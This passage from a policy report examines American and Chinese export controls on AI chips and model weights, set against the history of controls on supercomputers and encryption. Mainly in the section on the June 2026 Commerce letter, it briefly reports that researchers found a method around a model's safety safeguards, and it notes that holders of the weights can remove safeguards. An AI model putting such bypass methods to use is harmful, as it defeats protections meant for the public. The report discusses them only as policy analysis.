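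The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so a controlled chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made machine. This resembles the treatment of satellites with American connectors.

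On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it had been investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. A week later Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where the chips are. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop, so it is too early to know how well the rule works. AIAIAI.FYI estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business because of it.

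### Few suppliers

In 1995, any competent manufacturer could build a fast server from mass-market processors. But only a few companies, nearly all of them American, design leading AI chips, and most of them rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and the South Korean company SK Hynix has about 60 per cent of that market.

Further back in the supply chain, only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines. These print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength makes finer patterns possible. The Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. Chinese factories use older machines that print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

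An ASML machine would have rated as highly controllable on the test that Goodman and colleagues devised for computers in 1995. It is enormous and costs well over $100 million, and ASML sells it directly to a handful of customers, who depend on the company's engineers to keep it running.

Chips have still leaked from the tight supply chain. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had probably used the company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for its own AI processors. The November rule responds to such evasion by requiring factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted, and it gives them fewer ways to show otherwise when the customer is based in certain countries. CNAS also notes a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype is a long way from a machine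 that makes chips reliably in a factory, but it suggests that ASML's monopoly will not be permanent.

Chinese production is still small. CNAS averaged two widely differing forecasts and expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, though solving the memory shortage could raise that number a lot. FDD Action, which lobbies for tighter controls, cites a former official's estimate in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful in 2027. If that estimate is right, ordinary Chinese products are not catching up with the American limit the way ordinary computers did within a year or two in the 1990s.

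### Very many chips at once

The best reason to think that export controls might work better on AI chips than they did on supercomputers is that a few smuggled chips would not matter much. One smuggled supercomputer could meet a Russian weapons laboratory's needs, but a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, with as much power as a small town uses.

An AI chip is much harder to track than a supercomputer, in part because it fits in a suitcase. Chips also sell in far larger numbers. Computer makers in the 1990s expected to lose track of a model's units by the time they had sold several thousand. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025, many of them through server makers and cloud companies.

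There have also been many leaks. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he did not say how many. Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres and getting the impression that Megaspeed did not want the inspectors to look inside some of the boxes. Nvidia's sales to the company had been worth a reported $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

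SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer chips if many are newer models that use more power. This is one company's estimate, and it covers an unstated number of years. But if the true total is even half that, smugglers have brought in more computing power than CNAS expected China to make in 2026.

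The need to buy many chips therefore did not stop large-scale smuggling, but it does mean that smuggling leaves traces, such as large orders from little-known companies. Someone noticed Megaspeed, although officials took months to act.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by Rhodium Group, a research company that follows China's economy, estimates what better enforcement could still achieve. The table gives the American stock of computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

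| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies may rent from big American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter: controls on renting and smuggling work, and H200 licences end | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American stock is the same under both policies, tighter enforcement would leave Chinese companies in 2027 with a little over half of the computing power they would have under the looser policy. By 2030 the outcome depends more on how fast Chinese factories expand. If they expand quickly, the United States would have only five times as much computing power as China even with strict enforcement, which is no better than its lead under a looser policy with slow Chinese expansion. On these numbers, controls on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than controls on chips.

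Rhodium thinks the likeliest outcome is somewhere in between, because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the United States from committing to either policy.

### The case that controls buy time

CNAS holds that a shortage of chips limits Chinese AI companies more than anything else, and that the companies say so themselves. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led AI work at the Chinese company Alibaba, estimated that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times greater than China's. If American capacity keeps tripling every year, the lead will grow even if China keeps its current chips and buys a few more.

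CNAS thought the H200 sales gave away the main American advantage and that the safeguards were close to unenforceable. A buyer must promise not to serve the Chinese military, but once in China, chips can move between companies and others can use them remotely. Chinese law also requires companies to help the security services. Nearly three quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. The Bucy report also doubted buyers' promises of civilian use.

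The argument that export controls lose sales for American companies did much to end the encryption controls, but it is also weaker for AI chips, at least for now. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the company's most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably sell any chip it cannot sell in China to a buyer in the United States.

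### The case that they are futile or self-defeating

Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that hardware controls cannot keep up with workarounds. Their main example was the Chinese internet company Tencent, which built a large model called Hunyuan-Large using H20 chips, which were legal to buy at the time. Better software and training methods made up for the weaker chip. In the 1990s, programmers similarly made up for slower computers in military work.

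The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Tencent got good results from chips that Nvidia designed to fall just below the limit, which may only mean that the limit was too high. Better methods also help American companies, which have more chips to use them on.

*Backfire* (2025), a report on Huawei, argues that American restrictions pushed the company to develop its own products and cost its American suppliers sales. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours the technology industry's positions. Lewis's essay on the H200 adds that earlier attempts to control commercial technology mostly failed. Huang favours selling to China, which he argues will stay dependent on American technology if it can buy it and will build its own if it can't.

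China's reaction to the H200 fits poorly with Huang's theory. When the United States offered the chips, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them, apparently to protect demand for Huawei's. This is what one would expect if China wanted its own chip industry regardless of American controls, as it did with rockets. A defender of the theory could reply that by 2026, after four years of changing rules, no sensible Chinese company would build its business on a supply that Washington could cut off, just as European satellite makers stopped trusting American parts. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. If the second one is, selling chips now would do little to restore China's dependence on them.

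Chinese state media expect tighter controls to speed up China's shift to domestic chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes analysts who think the controls could partly limit access to advanced computing while cheap AI services create a market for domestic chips. The analysts concede that training the most advanced models would be a problem.

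### Chips as enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes guarding AI chips much as governments guard the material for nuclear weapons. Governments would track every advanced chip, check buyers, watch for resale, and require chips that could confirm their own location. The comparison with enriched uranium has some force because both are hard to make, come from a few plants that governments can watch, and are needed in large amounts.

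The comparison with highly enriched uranium fails because AI chips have far more owners and can be used remotely. Governments control nearly all highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can hope to account for it by the kilogram. Millions of AI chips belong to private companies that use them for advertising, medicine and customer service. A company in Hangzhou can also use a chip in Singapore over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. The November rule addresses remote use by monitoring data centres' customers, and the nuclear system has no equivalent.

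Part of the proposal is becoming practical, however. Tracking software was a suggestion in 2025, and Nvidia now requires it for some foreign customers. It is not yet clear how well the software resists a determined smuggler who has the hardware and plenty of time.

### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

Congress has been considering a more modest approach than the nuclear model. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) presents it as an extension of the system under which Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976. Before approving a sale of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries, the administration would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to block it with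 a joint resolution. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered every chip at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that, as introduced, the bill would also have ended existing licences and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a strategy.

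In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got a different version into the Senate's annual defence bill. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access, and it could not give blanket approvals. Banks's summary did not mention a power to block sales.

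On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to put the measure in the final defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the agreed text has both the 18-month ban, which would cover Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, and the 30-day review of other sales. The defence bill would also include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and would give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened its rules on servicing machines already in China,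 so that companies would need American permission instead of facing a ban.

As of 5 December, neither chamber had passed the final bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to have an earlier measure by Banks removed.

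China objected as soon as the three bills were attached to the Senate's draft. Its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The arms-sale comparison makes the review sound stronger than it would be. Chips would stay on the Commerce list, and Nvidia would not have to register as an arms maker or name every final user of every product. Only the last step of the arms process, review by Congress, would apply to chips. To block a sale, Congress would need to pass a joint resolution and get the President's signature, or override a veto with two thirds of both chambers. A President whose officials had approved the sale would have little reason to sign. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump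 vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

A 30-day wait would still have some effect, because members of Congress would learn about each sale in time to oppose it. In the Megaspeed case, much of the anger in Congress was about what the Commerce Department had known but not acted on.

The 18-month ban would change more, because it would take the decision away from the President, as Congress did with communications satellites in 1998. The 1998 law had no end date, and the President did not get the power back for 14 years. If the chip ban becomes law this month, it will expire around the middle of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

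## What happened when governments put export controls on AI models?

The United States tried to control exports of AI model weights in January 2025 and online access to models in June 2026, and gave up both times. China published a draft in October 2026 that covers a wider range of AI technology but leaves ordinary online use alone. An AI chip has to be shipped across a border, but a model's weights are a file, as easy to copy as an encryption program. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, though, and most customers never handle the weights. They send a question to a data centre, which runs the model and sends back the answer. A government that wants to treat a model as an export therefore has to decide whether to control the file or the service.

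### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same rule sorted countries into three groups for chip exports.

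Officials counted operations because they considered training compute a reasonable stand-in for what a model can do. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they could tell in advance whether they would need a licence. In the bureau's example, a very simple network needs six operations per weight for each piece of training data, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. By the same formula, a language model with a trillion weights would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion words or word fragments. Ten thousand H100 chips running at their theoretical top speed would take about 117 days to do this, and chips run much slower in real training.

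The bureau saw no point in a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too. It expected the next generation of models to make it much easier for people without expert training to do dangerous things, such as develop chemical or biological weapons.

An American developer would have needed a licence to give a Brazilian bank a copy of such a model to run on the bank's own servers, and officials would have started from a presumption of refusal. They reasoned that one stolen copy could spread everywhere and nobody could recall it. A bank in Britain, Japan or any of 16 other favoured places could have received the weights without a licence if it met certain security conditions. The developer could also have kept a copy in its own data centre in Brazil on the same terms. Giving foreign engineers at American companies access to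 the weights did not count as a deemed export.

The rule did not limit use of a model over the internet, so the Brazilian bank could have sent as many questions as it liked to the strongest American model, as long as the weights stayed where they were. Developers build safeguards into their online services to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards much more easily than an online user can.

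### A limit that rose with open models

The rule exempted all open-weight models. No open model was then known to have been trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the bureau judged that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. It gave the example of small companies that had built leading translation programs on open models.

The exemption created a problem for closed models. If anyone could download a strong open model, requiring a licence for a weaker closed one would protect nothing, since nobody would bother to steal it. The bureau therefore let the threshold rise as open models improved, but never fall below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A closed model needed no licence if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model. The bureau also wanted companies to be able to rely on the threshold,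 so it did not want the number to fall when someone found a more efficient training method.

A second provision dealt with companies that download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. They needed no licence if the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or within a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the entry on the Commerce list has 2.5.)

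The table covers two cases, one where the best open model is fairly weak and one where someone has published a much stronger one. Both are based on the assumption that matching each open model would take as many operations as were used to train it.

| | Matching the best open model takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Matching it takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models need a licence from | 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
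| Extra private training allowed on an open model | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because a quarter would be only 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| A closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Licence needed | No licence |
| The best open model plus 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of private training | Licence needed | No licence |

Both limits start to rise at the same point, when matching the best open model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

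The bureau also anticipated that developers could get around the count by training a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes few operations and passes on much of the large model's ability. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data that came from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent producing that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. A small model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but was trained mostly on such data from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would have counted as more than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

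The floating threshold handled foreign availability better than any of the computer controls, whose limits officials had to raise by hand and usually raised late. It resembled the satellite rule of 2020, which lifts most conditions once a foreign company sells comparable images. It also meant a Chinese company could loosen an American control by publishing a good model. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model that surprised most observers.

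The count of computing operations was the weaker part of the design. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design, without using more computing power. A developer with better methods could have stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exported, without a licence, a model more capable than a competitor's that needed one. The bureau knew the measure was imperfect and promised to consider others.

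Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so its effectiveness was never tested. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Morrison Foerster reports that the chip rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the earlier rule and removed the entry for model weights from the Commerce list.

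### The letter of 12 June 2026

The same department imposed a much broader control on one company, Anthropic, thirteen months after it dropped the weights rule. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, had just released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

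On the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule would not have covered.

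The letter took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Exporters of physical goods are used to checking where a shipment is going, but a company that sells subscriptions online may know a customer's email address and payment card and has rarely had a reason to ask about citizenship. The seller of encryption boxes had a similar difficulty with its Belgian distributor's customers in 1992.

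Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about sales to particular Chinese customers, and had often followed them with a public rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

### What was the government worried about?

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but it cited a provision meant to keep civilian technology from adversaries' military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. This raised fears that attackers could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write programs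 to exploit them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the researchers apparently worked at Amazon and, citing anonymous sources, that officials may have feared a Chinese-linked group would use the method.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed almost all of this. The company said the method was narrow and had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if a finding like this were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic later reported that other models it tested could produce the same result, including several of its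 own older models, two from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But the government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders had only Anthropic's results. If those results are right, the reported method gave a foreign user nothing that a Chinese company did not already offer. Officials could still reasonably worry about the next method, because Anthropic thought someone would probably find a general way around its safeguards eventually, and it described the model behind them as the world's strongest at cybersecurity.

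S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Some people suspected a grudge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this proves a motive, but a published threshold that applied to every company would have left less room for suspicion.

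### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted.

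The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense as export control, because officials could review a list of 100 organisations but not all of Fable's users. Fable 5 had the characteristics of a commodity, except that it had only one maker.

On 30 June, after 18 days, the department withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Bove adds that the company promised to let federal officials test its leading models before release. It had also trained a new filter to block the behaviour in the original report. This early access is much like the technical review that encryption companies had to pass from 2000 before exporting, except that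 no regulation requires it.

The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI did so, but Axios reported that the company called such reviews unsustainable.

The letter treated allies and adversaries alike. British users lost access on the same terms as Chinese users, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. All the organisations on the 26 June list were American. The 2025 rule, by contrast, had exempted 18 allies and partners.

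Critics also pointed to foreign competition. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. The dates are equally consistent with this explanation and with officials getting the commitments they wanted. The government did not say which mattered more.

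### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the question and answer cross the border, but the model's weights stay in Virginia. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether the company running the model has exported anything.

The Commerce Department's own record supports the view that it does not have power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department this power, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

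Mayer Brown raises two further problems. The export rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The provision on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every country. In the government's favour, a 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a model that can find unknown software flaws could plausibly qualify.

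A narrower theory, in which only answers that contain controlled information count as exports, would be easier to defend. But it would justify controls on only a small number of answers, whereas requiring a licence for the whole model also stops a Canadian office worker from getting help with a spreadsheet.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The government withdrew the requirement so soon that the courts may never decide whether it did. In its November rule on remote use of AI chips, the department took the legally safer approach of requiring licences for the chips themselves.

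### China's draft

For more than a year, observers had speculated that China would eventually stop its companies from giving away their best models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some people thought this settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. He thought the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

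AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in a draft of 16 October, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

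If a Chinese company had a model on the list, a customer in Jakarta could use it through an app with no paperwork. If the customer wanted the model installed on servers in Indonesia, the company would need a licence. It would apparently also need a licence, though a simpler one, to publish the weights for anyone to download. Since 2000, American publishers of open-source encryption have only had to send the government an email.

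The list was still a draft at the start of December. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The government can therefore learn of sensitive exports before they happen, even though it cannot yet refuse a licence under the new list.

| | American rule, January 2025 | American letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
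|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Closed weights trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
| Foreigners using a model online | Free | Licence needed | Free |
| Open weights | Free | Not affected | Free if already public, simplified licence for new releases |
| What happened | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Still a draft, but companies must register exports |

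Much depends on how easily Chinese officials would grant the simplified licences. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so refusing licences could do more to keep powerful weights off the internet than anything the US government has tried.

### How far behind are open models?

A control on closed weights can protect a capability only until someone publishes an open model that has it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, it estimated an average lag of about three months. It used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may have shrunk less than the difference between them. In December 2026 the best open models were still some months behind.

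In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which brought the question to Washington. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. American companies were already competing with cheaper Chinese models that customers could adapt and run on their own machines.

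Some of the proposals that followed would restrict Chinese models inside the United States. An essay in Lawfare mentions a plan to make companies liable for hosting them, and a remark by the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Such measures might protect American customers' data or American developers' sales, but they would not take the models away from anyone abroad.

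The lag averages a few months but varies widely between tasks. If Anthropic's tests are right, it was zero on the disputed task of June 2026, because Kimi K2.7 could already do it. Anthropic did not claim that any open model matched Mythos 5 at cybersecurity in general. The lag also looks shorter when researchers measure it from a model's public release. Anthropic had given selected users an earlier version of Mythos months before the public could use Fable, so the strongest capability existed well before outsiders could compare it with other models.

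The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. If the owners of important software get a flaw-finding model three months before attackers have one as good, they can repair many of the flaws. This was why defenders got Mythos first. A short delay is less useful when there is nothing to repair, as with a model that helps someone make a weapon.

### Controls before publication

A licence requirement cannot bring back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this fact and argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning stages that everyone building the technology has to pass through and that few suppliers control. For an open model, the useful chokepoints must come before publication.

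The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on China, lists four things to restrict: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and the know-how for building models. It wants to delay Chinese developers and raise their costs while the United States and its allies expand their own supply, but does not expect to stop China altogether. Its list is close to the Bucy report's advice to guard know-how and special equipment.

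The weights of a closed model are a chokepoint as long as they stay secret. Someone who steals a copy has everything a download would provide. The security conditions in the 2025 rule were aimed at this risk, and a company can guard its weights without checking its customers' nationality.

Several critics hold that controls cannot keep the United States ahead in AI. Chatham House argues that Chinese laboratories adapt to hardware limits, citing DeepSeek's competitive open models. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to technology keeps the country ahead. According to another essay, in Just Security, controls can no longer determine who leads in AI because open releases and developers around the world spread each advance.

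These critics accept that controls have some effect. Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, and the Just Security essay accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. Khawam, in turn, accepts that published weights can't be controlled. They disagree mainly about how much a shortage of chips still holds developers back, now that better methods can partly make up for it.

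Like Tencent's success, DeepSeek's doesn't settle this, because the chips it used to train its V3 model also complied with the rules at the time. A leading open model from a company that had no access to restricted chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled, would be a fairer test. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that a company had no such access, because smuggled sales aren't public and developers in China have little reason to disclose where their chips came from.

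## Can a government license the publication of code or model weights?

A government that wants to control open weights has to act before they are published. In the United States, this raises a problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The weights rule of January 2025 avoided the problem by exempting open-weight models. The government had faced the same problem with encryption since the 1970s, and it usually backed down or changed its rules before a court could settle the matter.

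### The attempt to classify cryptography

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person is a professor who has never worked for the government. Diffie and Landau write that in the 1970s the NSA wanted the same kind of power over cryptography. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group to study the question. The NSA hoped the group would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the group proposed only a two-year trial in which authors could choose to send the NSA their papers before publishing them.

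The NSA also tried other ways to control cryptographic research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes a secrecy order, later lifted, that the NSA imposed on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, applied for a National Science Foundation grant. The NSA offered to take over funding for all unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund this research.

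The voluntary review was still running in 1996. The National Research Council found no sign that it had discouraged academic research in the long term, which is unsurprising because authors could refuse any change the NSA requested.

### PGP and the book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and gave no reason.

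The year before the investigation ended, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The arms rules did not cover material on sale in bookshops, and the government never challenged the book. Diffie and Landau suggest that this is why the investigation ended, but their only evidence is the timing. Prosecutors also had the difficulty that someone other than the man under investigation had put the program on the internet.

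The book showed how odd the rules were, because a scanner could turn uncontrolled print back into a file that needed a licence. When the Bureau of Export Administration took over encryption in December 1996, it reserved the right to control scannable print but never used it. In 1997 PGP's supporters legally took printed volumes of a newer version to Europe, where about 70 volunteers scanned and corrected the pages until they had a working program.

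### Why courts distrust licences to publish

A government can punish people after they publish something harmful, or it can require them to get permission first. Requiring permission is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that a prior restraint on speech is unconstitutional.

If the law punishes publication afterward, the publisher decides whether to go ahead, and the government then has to convince a court that this particular publication broke the law. Under a licensing system, an official can silence an applicant just by not answering, and someone who publishes harmless material without a licence is still guilty. Officials will also get more blame for approving something dangerous than for refusing something harmless, and the public never sees what they refused.

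The presumption against blocking publication in advance can be overcome, at least for a while. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but several justices accepted that a grave enough danger could justify such an order. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used public sources. The order lasted until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. Diffie and Landau think the government would almost certainly have lost on appeal and was glad of a reason to drop it.

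The Supreme Court has also allowed some licensing of speech, with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required the censor to decide quickly. A censor who refused a license had to go to court and prove the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly. The export rules of the 1990s had none of these safeguards.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three people sued over those rules. Each wanted to publish encryption source code, and the courts gave them three different answers.

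In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department said that anyone could export the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition, partly because each program on it had its own file and was easy to turn into working software. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's lawsuit. The judge assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was regulating what the code did rather than what it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before a court had ruled again on Karn's free-speech claim.

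As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and was told that he needed a munitions licence. He sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in his favour, first on the arms rules and then on the Commerce rules that replaced them. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint without the *Freedman* safeguards. For example, officials had to decide on an application or pass it to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline.

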